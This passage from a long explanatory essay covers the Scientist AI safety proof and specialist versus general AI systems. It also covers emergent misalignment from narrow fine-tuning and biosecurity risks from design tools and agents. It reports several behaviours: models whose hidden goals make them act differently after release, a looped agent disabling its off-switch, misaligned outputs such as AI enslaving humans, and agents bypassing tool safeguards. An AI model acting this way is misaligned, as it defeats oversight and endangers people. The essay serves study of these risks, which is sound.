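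Errors that consistently served some hidden purpose would be more worrying. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues try to show that training is unlikely to produce them. Their design includes a guardrail that withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. They call a predictor dangerous if it would still raise that risk above a set limit despite the guardrail. To do so, it would generally have to underestimate the harm of many separate answers.

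They group predictors into bands by loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and prove that at every step of training:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any band of predictors with similar loss. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

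The proof's value depends on whether C and R are small, and nobody can compute either number directly for a practical system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect C to be small because training contains no signal that rewards harmful consequences. They expect R to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor monitoring a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in 100 made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

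Bengio, Richardson and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. But if a predictor failed to recognise one style of manipulation, it might approve it in every conversation, so a single flaw could produce all 10,000 mistakes. The share of dangerous predictors could then be far larger, closer to one in 100. They accept that their argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions where the predictor can vary widely with little effect on its loss.

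Experiments could more easily count against the theory than confirm it. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would be weaker evidence that R is small, because the search might have missed them.

The design would also require the system to write out some of its reasons as statements with probabilities and base its answer partly on them. This might expose reasoning about a hidden goal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs it never puts into words, so the written reasons may be incomplete.

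Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, so the system becomes safe if the exact posterior behind the guardrail is safe. More computation should therefore make this system safer, whereas they cite evidence that it makes current systems more prone to deception. The result gives no guarantee for a particular network with limited computation, and it can't protect against hazards that the data don't reveal.

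### Whether good prediction needs a goal

In theory, an ideal predictor does not need a goal. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that considers every computable theory and gives shorter ones more weight, much as the Scientist AI would. Its definition contains no reward. Marcus Hutter later added rewards and planning to this predictor to define an ideal agent, known as universal AI, which Genewein and colleagues treat as the endpoint of machine intelligence.

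Solomonoff's predictor would need unlimited computation, however. A practical system has to choose which theories to examine, which databases to consult and which experiments to recommend. Choosing well requires searching for whatever will improve its predictions.

Bengio and colleagues include such a search in their design. One network would propose experiments based on how much each is expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories. For the solvent, it would favour a test for which A and B predict different results, and people would decide whether to run it. This partly answers Gwern's argument that systems learn faster when they choose their own examples, because the system can choose an example without carrying out the experiment itself.

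Good prediction may therefore need search directed at a target, but the target can be as limited as a better answer to the present question. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues require that the success of any learned component that selects tools be measured by better prediction, not by changes in the world. The search could still become dangerous, as Bostrom feared, if it could acquire more computers to improve its answer. The limits on affordances therefore matter even if the system has no lasting goal.

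It is less clear that such a system could compete with agents. Developers now improve agents by training them on long tasks, but training the predictor on the effects of its actions would break the rule meant to keep it free of goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues answer that separate, readable software can take the actions and query the predictor for advice. They have not shown that this would perform as well as an agent trained on the whole task.

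A safe predictor that fell several years behind other AI systems would lose sales, and it also could not reliably check those systems' actions. Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI for this purpose, and they say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards.

### Loops, misuse and adoption

People could still turn the Scientist AI into an agent by running it in a loop. The loop would pursue the user's goal even if every answer were honest. If that goal were to maximise a company's profits indefinitely, the system might correctly predict that disabling the off-switch would help. The reason to seek power would then come from the goal in the user's question rather than from the network.

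An agent made by adding software around a Scientist AI would still have an advantage over one built from a model trained on long tasks, because an inspector could read the goal written into the software, whereas the trained model may have dispositions that nobody chose. But this helps only if someone inspects the software. A company that hosts the system can require a guardrail, but a thief who copies its parameters can leave the guardrail out. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agentic extensions among the current research at the Montreal nonprofit, where Bengio is scientific director.

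Honesty offers little protection against misuse either. Someone planning a propaganda campaign would benefit from accurate predictions of how voters will respond, and a general system would be useful for many other harmful projects. A guardrail could block some requests, but the danger here comes from the user's goals, so the predictor's lack of goals would not help.

Even a successful design would reduce risk only if people used it. BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* raises this objection, noting that LawZero has to persuade companies such as OpenAI and Google to test and adopt its system. Many of them already sell agents, so a guardrail that works alongside those agents may be easier to sell than a replacement for them.

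### What LawZero had built by late 2026

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio was "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. His confidence was based on research that had not yet produced a finished system. The safety argument published in July sets out what the software that separates facts from claims must do, but it does not supply a complete algorithm and leaves the main experiments to future work. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only on specialised subjects with short theories.

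LawZero can now attempt larger tests. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of the Scientist AI at scale. Canada and Germany have also committed up to $300 million to LawZero. In the short term, it could build a guardrail by adapting an existing language model, but that model would still have whatever it had learned from imitating people.

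The research that LawZero listed in late November 2026 included no test of a complete Scientist AI. It did include an experiment on existing language models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off some signals or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could identify the disturbed sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two disturbances apart.

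Developers sometimes switch off signals this way during training, so a model might be able to use the disturbance as a clue that it is being trained. A system with a hidden goal could then behave well in training and differently after release. The experiment did not find such a goal, but it suggests that a network may get information about training even when the written questions contain none.

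## Whether specialist systems can become general

Developers who doubt that they can keep a general system free of goals can build specialist systems instead. This precaution works only if the specialist systems stay narrow and good enough that people keep using them. A specialist system might become general on its own, or its developers might broaden it. A general system might also do the same job better and replace it.

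### Whether AlphaZero could become a general agent

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, taught itself to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than any human. Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that such a program cannot become a general agent by improving itself, however well it learns to play.

They start from a standard account in philosophy, which explains actions by beliefs, which represent how the world is, and desires, which are dispositions to bring something about. They ascribe both to a machine whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour, so even a thermostat has a desire in this sense. A desire is "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations, usually by combining with beliefs to produce more specific desires. For example, a hungry rabbit that notices a salad acquires a desire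 to eat it. AlphaZero's desire to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position can only produce desires about the board, such as moving a pawn from d2 to d3. If it had the broader desire to win chess matches, it would have a reason to persuade people to play against it.

The argument then relies on a difference in how beliefs and desires arise. Looking out of the window can make someone believe that it is raining, but it can't make them want rain unless they already want something connected with it. New desires therefore have to come from older ones or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. A machine that wanted to make paper clips could come to want to beat AlphaZero at chess if winning would help it make more, but AlphaZero could never come to want to make paper clips, because all its desires concern the board.

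Jebari and Lundborg accept that people could build a general agent deliberately. They also discuss "Iron Ore AI", a machine with the broad goal of producing pig iron from ore. At first it is so limited that its makers mistake it for a specialist, but as it learns more it discovers ore under people's homes. Jebari and Lundborg think developers are unlikely to build such a machine by mistake, but do not argue for this in detail.

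In *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, Ngo mainly objects that their argument makes it hard to explain how a system gets its first desire. A network has no desires before it is trained on the video game StarCraft, but training changes its parameters until it plays to win. A system can therefore acquire a desire either by working out how to satisfy an old one or by being modified, and the argument rules out only the first. Training in a sufficiently complex environment might produce a general agent from a network that did not start as one. Whether this counts as a system becoming general "by itself" depends on whether one treats the training procedure as part of the system, which Ngo considers an arbitrary choice.

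Ngo is right about training, but Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion still holds for AlphaZero. Once its parameters are fixed, it cannot acquire an interest in anything beyond the board. Even if training continued indefinitely, it would practise only board games, and nothing would reward a wider aim. AlphaZero is limited in this way because of its narrow training environment, not because of the nature of desire. A language model, by contrast, trains on text about nearly every human activity. One reader of Ngo's reply pointed out that GPT-3 could learn to behave like an agent because people are agents and it has to predict what they write. The reader also complained that the paper offers no way to tell a harmless specialist from an Iron Ore AI in advance.

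### How developers widen a system

Ngo argues that developers could reach highly capable AI either by optimising systems for each task (the task-based route) or by building systems that generalise (the generalisation-based route). He compares the task-based route to electricity, because engineers had to design a separate way of using it for each appliance.

The task-based route needs a great deal of data or practice for each job, and Ngo gives chief executive as an example of a job that offers too little. A chess program can play millions of games in a day, but a decision about a company's strategy may take years to show results, and nobody can repeat it under the same conditions. A developer who wanted an AI chief executive would have to train it mainly on other tasks and rely on those skills carrying over. Drexler expects services to scale up to such work too, but if Ngo is right, developers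 will have the strongest reason to build general systems for jobs that are rare, powerful and slow to show results.

DeepMind's game-playing programs show how developers can widen a system step by step, each time removing something that people had supplied for a particular game. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human games and played only Go. AlphaZero needed no human games and used the same learning method for three board games, although programmers still gave it the rules of each. MuZero, from 2019, learned to predict the results of its moves instead of calculating them from the rules, so it could learn 57 Atari video games as well as the three board games.

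The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine (2018), "I'm not sure the ideas in AlphaZero generalize readily." A year later, DeepMind partly addressed his doubt with MuZero, which used a more general method. But DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game, and the network that played Go could not play chess. As in Drexler's model, a general development process produced specialist systems.

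### Why broad training can improve narrow skills

Statistics gives one reason to expect general systems to outperform specialists. Suppose three researchers each measure something unrelated, such as the rainfall in a town, the weight of a beetle and the length of a bridge. Each has a single measurement, in units chosen so that the random error has a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein showed that, for three or more quantities, a better method exists. One version multiplies every measurement by the same factor:

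estimate of quantity i = (1 − (p − 2)/S) × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the measurement of quantity i, p is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squares of all the measurements. If the three measurements are 1, 2 and 2, then S is 9 and the factor is 8/9, so the estimates are about 0.89, 1.78 and 1.78. The estimate of the beetle's weight now depends on the measurements of the rainfall and the bridge. Still, if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected total squared error is lower than with separate estimates, whatever the true values are. It falls from 3 to 2 if the true values are all 0, but hardly falls if they are far from 0.

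El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat Stein's paradox as theoretical support for training one system on all kinds of data, but they point out two weaknesses. The result doesn't account for computation, and a general system may need much more of it. It also assumes that the data are safe to combine. Combining data makes it easier to identify the people described, and it lets someone who plants false data in one place affect the results everywhere.

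The theorem also guarantees only a lower total error. Pooling can make the estimate of a single quantity worse, so a researcher who cares only about beetles may be better off without it. Pooling helps most when the tasks have something in common. A recommendation system, for example, can learn a viewer's tastes much faster by also using data from similar viewers.

Some narrow skills may also be very hard to learn without broader training. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this with an artificial task. A small network receives a string of 0s and 1s and has to output whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Four easy versions of the task each involve four positions, and a hard version involves all 16. Of 40 networks trained on all five versions, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, while none of the 40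 trained on the hard version alone did. A likely explanation is that the networks trained on all five versions first learn the easy ones and then combine the results.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars do not have to learn from a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that a system may need broad training to learn a narrow skill, but not how often this happens in real work.

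### Specialists against general models

Programming contests offer an unusually direct comparison of specialist and general systems. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared a system that it had specialised for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, with a later general model. OpenAI built the specialised system, o1-ioi, by giving the general model o1 extra training on programming and a hand-designed procedure for choosing answers. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs and grouped those that behaved alike. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

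On the contest website Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training raised this to 1807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. The later general model, o3, reached 2724 without a procedure designed for contests. At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600. When OpenAI gave o3 the same problems and limit of 50 submissions, it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, for instance by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of a faster one.

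This comparison shows that a general model can quickly overtake a specialised one, but not that specialisation is useless. Specialisation had helped o1 considerably, and o3 was also a stronger model because OpenAI trained it with far more computation.

More recent results from the chipmaker NVIDIA separate the two effects better. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained a small general model further on programming contests. Its average score for a single attempt at the 2025 olympiad rose from 21.7% to 48.5%, slightly above the 45.5% scored by a general model from the same family with about 18 times as many parameters. But GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer, scored 66.0%. Specialisation can thus make up for a large difference in size, though a good enough general model will still score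 higher.

Ficek and colleagues then specialised the larger model for the 2026 olympiad and ran it live under the contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. The specialist depended on general models, since it began as one and learned from solutions written by GLM-5.2. Repeated attempts with feedback from the judges also contributed a great deal. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version averaged 304 points with a single attempt and 502 after five rounds. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had already used a similar search to take an openly available general model to a gold-medal score.

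In competition mathematics, general models overtook specialist systems in about a year. In 2024 two specialised DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point below gold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 general language models from Google and OpenAI worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limits and scored 35, enough for gold. Google had given its model extra practice in mathematics, so it too was a general model with some specialisation. Older specialist systems also influenced later ones. AlphaProof, for example, combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method.

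Specialists still lead elsewhere. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, as AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Chess is an older example. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts the rating of the chess program Stockfish at 3700, more than 800 points above the human record. The essay also gives a position in which White has extra pieces that cannot achieve anything. People easily recognise it as a draw, but Stockfish misjudges it. A specialist can therefore be far better than people at its task and still lack some of their understanding of it.

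These specialists work in fields with plentiful data or unlimited practice, where the outcome of a forecast or a game soon shows whether the system was right, and their inputs are not mainly text. Programming and mathematics also allow quick checks, but people describe the problems in language, so a general model's training on a wide range of text helps. General models will probably keep displacing specialists in work that people do through language. They have less of an advantage in weather forecasting, and a general model that needs a forecast can run the specialist.

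### Training a general model on one task

Many specialist systems now begin as general models, so their safety depends partly on whether developers can make a general model narrow. The usual method is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task could change a model's behaviour far outside that task. Nature published the work in 2026.

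Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code about 80% of the time. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, it also gave bad answers to 20% of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans, although the training examples contained nothing about enslaving people. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Nature Asia (2026) reported that it was still unclear how the behaviour spreads.

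OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). A model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Models trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not become misaligned. The effect also appeared in a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, where the only feedback was a score that rewarded wrong answers.

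Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They found a pattern of activity, which they called a "toxic persona", that grew stronger after the bad training. Strengthening it artificially made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. This suggests that the model already contained a representation of malicious characters and the narrow training made it more active.

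The spread is uneven, however. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the training examples. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting some training examples without changing their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer code, reduced the misalignment by about half on average. They found no single internal direction that accounted for the effect in every model, which is evidence against the idea that the model simply switches to an evil character.

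A task that seems narrow to the developer of a specialist system may not be narrow for the model. Medicine and finance are different professions, but giving advice in either means answering questions from people who want help. A model may therefore treat the two as similar, and training on one can then change how it handles the other. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers to questions outside their training subject 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

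Developers can keep the change narrow if they make an effort. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, reports models that give bad medical advice but answer other questions normally. The method adds a penalty to training:

total loss = loss on the narrow task + λ × change in behaviour on other subjects

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the change is measured by how far the model's probabilities for possible answers move from the original model's. Without the penalty, training tends to find the broad solution. The later *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* attributes this to the broad solution being more stable and more efficient. It also reports that experts surveyed in advance did not predict emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and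 colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrow solution by changing only the learning schedule, but no resulting model learned the task equally well while behaving better elsewhere.

Repairing a misaligned model may be harder than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on good and bad financial advice, with good answers that were much longer than the bad ones. The good advice repaired the model similarly quickly and even seemed to protect it against later bad training. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. This does not refute the earlier result, because the model and data were different, but it is a good reason to check for unintended differences in the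 training data before relying on a repair.

These experiments show that testing a model only on the task it was specialised for, such as summarising contracts, could miss changes elsewhere in the model. They do not imply that a model trained to summarise contracts will behave maliciously, because they used harmful training examples and most companies that specialise a model use correct ones.

### Removing the skills a specialist does not need

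Fine-tuning also leaves most of a general model's knowledge in place. A developer who wants a real specialist would have to remove the knowledge that the task does not need. This would be easy if each skill occupied its own part of the network, because the developer could delete the unneeded parts.

Michaud and colleagues found that skills are often spread across the network and mixed together. They trained small networks on two groups of their artificial tasks, then deleted neurons to remove the skills for one group and keep those for the other. The unwanted skill often survived, or returned after a little more training. When they first trained the network with a penalty that pushes whole groups of parameters towards zero, they could delete more of it, and the unwanted skill did not come back.

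They also tried to turn a language model with about a billion parameters into a specialist in Python programming. For a given model size and amount of training data, deleting parts of the general model and then retraining it worked better than training a small model from scratch or using distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. After enough retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the model had no separate set of Python neurons.

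This is encouraging for developers who want smaller and cheaper models, but it provides little evidence about safety, because a model could become efficient at writing Python and still retain a good deal of information about viruses. Michaud and colleagues did not test what their Python models could still do on other subjects, and they acknowledge that such tests would have made the work more complete.

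### One general ability or many separate ones

How far developers can narrow a model may depend on what its general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a model has learned many separate skills, developers should in principle be able to extract the few they want. If its intelligence comes mainly from one algorithm, a specialist as strong as a general model might need most of that algorithm too.

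Researchers have looked for a common factor in language models' test scores, as psychologists do with human intelligence tests. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues analysed about 100 models and found that a single component accounted for most of the variation in their benchmark scores, meaning that a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

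A strong common factor does not prove that the models share one algorithm. Developers who spend more on training usually improve every skill, so the scores would rise together even if the skills were separate inside the model. The samples were also all language models, which learn from broadly similar text. Adding Stockfish and a hurricane model would weaken the pattern, since each would score extremely well on one task and fail all the others. The common factor describes how companies currently build language models, but it does not show whether they could build strong specialists in another way.

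### How firmly a specialist stays narrow

The line between specialists and general systems is firm or weak depending on how people made the specialist:

| How people made the specialist | What keeps it narrow | What it would take to widen it |
|---|---|---|
| They trained it only on one domain, as with AlphaZero | It has never learned anything else | New data, a new training run and often a new design |
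| They removed parts of a general model | The other skills are gone, if the removal worked | Possibly only a little retraining |
| They fine-tuned a general model, as with o1-ioi | Very little, since most of its knowledge remains | A different prompt or some further training |
| They limited what users can ask a general model | The software around the model | Access to the model without that software |

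Turning a system trained only on one domain into a general system is harder than turning a general service into an agent, because it takes a developer with data, expertise and computing power. The other three kinds of specialist offer much less protection. All four may look identical to a customer who uses them for a single task, so an inspector would need to know how the developer trained the system and to test it on subjects outside its specialty.

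Economic pressure discourages companies from building the most firmly specialized systems, which are trained from scratch on narrow data. Companies can train a model this way on weather records because the data exist and forecasters will use the result every day. For most office work, it is cheaper to fine-tune or prompt a general model. A policy of building specialists would therefore change little if it accepted every product that performs one task, because companies could comply by putting narrow interfaces on general models.

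## How narrow systems can cause large-scale harm

A model trained only on DNA or molecular data is among the most specialized systems developers can build. It has no lasting goal and has learned nothing about off-switches, so it is unlikely to escape human control. Misuse requires much less of a model, which only has to produce output that a person can use to cause harm.

### What design models take in and return

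Biological and chemical design models propose candidates that might have the properties a user wants. A protein-design model takes requirements, such as a shape or a target to bind, and returns a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A genome model learns to predict the next letter of DNA, much as a language model predicts the next word, and can then write new stretches of DNA. A drug-discovery program proposes molecules, predicts properties such as potency and toxicity, and keeps those with the best scores.

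Medicine and weapons rely on the same predictions. A chemist who wants to avoid toxic molecules needs a model that recognises them, and a poisoner could use that model too. Narrowing it to predict only toxicity would not make it less useful to the poisoner. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes proteins designed to capture a pathogen so that a test can detect it, and others that bind to a virus and might treat an infection. It also warns that the models used to design them could help someone design new toxins.

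Redirecting such a model takes little effort, as researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals discovered while preparing a talk for an arms-control conference. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) recounts how they changed drug-discovery software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours the software had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a nerve agent, though nobody made any of them. The software was a specialist service before and after the change, and the harmful purpose came entirely from the people who ran it.

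In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, went further and tested their designs in living cells. They used genome models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, with a small, well-studied virus as the template. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses, and only laboratory work could show which ones. The experiment showed that a narrow model can design something that reproduces. Doctors may be able to use such viruses against bacteria that resist antibiotics. The models' developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the original training data.

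As a safeguard, companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available design software to change the sequences of proteins of concern while trying to preserve their structure. The companies' screening software could not reliably detect the rewritten versions. In *The Paraphrase Project*, the researchers worked with four DNA synthesis companies and developed updates that greatly improved detection. This took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

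Wittmann and colleagues did all of this by computer simulation, so they did not show that the rewritten proteins would work. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* reports a later laboratory test on harmless proteins. Design software could produce proteins with the right predicted structure, but these did not necessarily keep their activity. The software could not yet reliably rewrite a given protein so that it both worked and escaped detection. The gap in screening was real, but exploiting it would have been harder than the simulation alone suggested.

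### How many specialist tools are worrying

These cases come from a large and varied field. RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified more than 1,100 AI biological tools released since 2019 and assessed 57 of the most advanced for potential misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning that they needed a closer look. The other 29 fell into neither group.

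A rule covering all biological specialists would therefore include many harmless tools, but exempting them all would miss the 13. The count also doesn't measure how many people could use those tools successfully. RAND is now building an observatory to track new tools continuously, because a fixed list soon goes out of date.

*Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that chatbots mostly lower the skill an attacker needs, while some biological tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. It adds that the computation used in training predicts a chatbot's abilities well but may not predict a biological tool's, which matters for legal thresholds based on computation.

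### What stands between a design and a catastrophe

Before a designed sequence can infect anyone, someone has to obtain the physical material, get the design to work, produce enough of it and spread it, all without attracting attention. A design model offers little help with most of these stages, and failure at one may send the attacker back to an earlier one. Once it spreads, vaccines, treatments and public-health measures can still limit the damage.

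Design itself also remains difficult. In 2025 the US National Academies concluded that no available AI tool could design a new working virus from scratch, partly because the necessary data did not exist. The experiment later that year on viruses that infect bacteria weakens this conclusion but does not overturn it for viruses that cause human disease. Its designers worked from a simple template and could test hundreds of candidates safely. Whether a virus will spread between people depends on interactions with human cells and immune systems, which are much harder to predict or test.

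Automation could remove some of the manual work. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments on DNA. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and fixed some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved no work on cells or animals. Someone requesting an experiment there may need little expertise only because other people have already supplied it.

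### What general chatbots add for a novice

General models could help an attacker with the steps that a design tool leaves out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 people who had little or no experience of laboratory work. Of these, 77 were randomly given access to the internet and the best chatbots of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

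The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four did so with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a considerable effect in either direction. Chatbot users tended to do better on other measures, including growing cells (68.8% to 55.3%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

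One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing something rather than reading about it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalyses one of the tasks using the participants' conversations and notebooks, and suggests that bad advice was also to blame. The original analysis recorded that 56 chatbot users requested the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked.

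The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and that they handled poorly written questions better. This doesn't show how a new trial would turn out, because participants with better advice might still fail at the hands-on stage. But the original result is only weak evidence that current models would make no difference.

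Chatbots have already helped novices much more with work done on a computer. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets where the two were compared. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, as happened in advanced chess. An agent that works alone might therefore be more useful to an attacker than a chatbot that advises a novice.

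### General agents that operate specialist tools

Specialist biological tools are often difficult to use because a person may have to choose among hundreds of them, prepare data in an unusual format, write programs to connect them and interpret technical output. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents based on seven leading language models could do this work.

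The agents were good at identifying which tool performs a given function, and many scored around 80%. Their accuracy fell when they had to work out what a realistic project required. Lee and colleagues then asked them to operate two tools, one for prediction and one for protein design. Most could do so at least some of the time, but few were consistent, and mishandling data was a common cause of failure. Giving an agent more biological information did not reliably help. Models hosted only on their developers' servers also frequently refused requests that looked risky.

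An agent might not need access to an existing tool. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological tools from training data and a limited description of each tool, with fixed time and computing power and no internet connection. The agents could largely reproduce some tools but did poorly on a highly complex one. Some agents may have partly remembered published code from their training. Even so, the results suggest that withholding a tool offers less protection if its developers publish a detailed description and the data.

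The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the leading AI developers, treats the combination of general agents and biological tools as a risk in its own right. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), it expects agents both to lower the barriers to using these tools and to increase the worst harm that a skilled attacker could achieve. It also warns that safeguards inside individual tools will probably not be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. It recommends testing agents and tools together and monitoring what an agent does across many steps.

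Modest assistance at every stage of a project can help an unskilled attacker more than perfect assistance at one stage. Suppose a project has five independent stages and the attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A specialist tool that makes one stage certain raises this to 1 in 10,000. A general assistant that doubles the chance at every stage, from 10% to 20%, raises it to 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100.

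The numbers are invented, and real stages are not independent. The calculation also leaves out how much harm a successful attack would do, which is where specialist tools matter most. The general assistant saves time for a government laboratory whose scientists can already manage every stage, while the specialist tool might provide a design they could not have found themselves. The general system accounts for most of the additional risk from a novice, who may have no use for a specialist tool until an agent can run it. The trial and the tests of agents concern novices and early steps, so they provide little evidence about what skilled teams could do.

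### When people supply the planning

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking concerns systems that combine advanced capability with planning and strategic awareness. A misused system needs only the capability, because a person can supply the planning and strategic awareness.

Narrow systems could also contribute to a permanent loss of human control, not just to single attacks. A machine could be superb at making paperclips but make no strategic plans and have no understanding of its own position. A person who wants power could write its plans, steer it whenever a decision calls for judgement, conceal its work from the authorities and expand its use until nobody else could resist. Humanity would then be as powerless as if the machine had taken over by itself. The computer worm Stuxnet was a similar case on a far smaller scale. It did sophisticated damage to Iranian nuclear centrifuges, but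 people had spent years planning the operation and gathering the intelligence for it.

The person and the machine together form an agent with all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the example could be taken to confirm his argument rather than challenge it. But it still matters which of them does the planning. Governments can use police, access controls and treaties against people who misuse a machine, whereas stopping a machine from developing dangerous goals is a technical problem. People who direct a machine also have to communicate with it and with one another, which gives investigators something to find. And a person can direct only so many machines at once, a limit that autonomous systems don't have.

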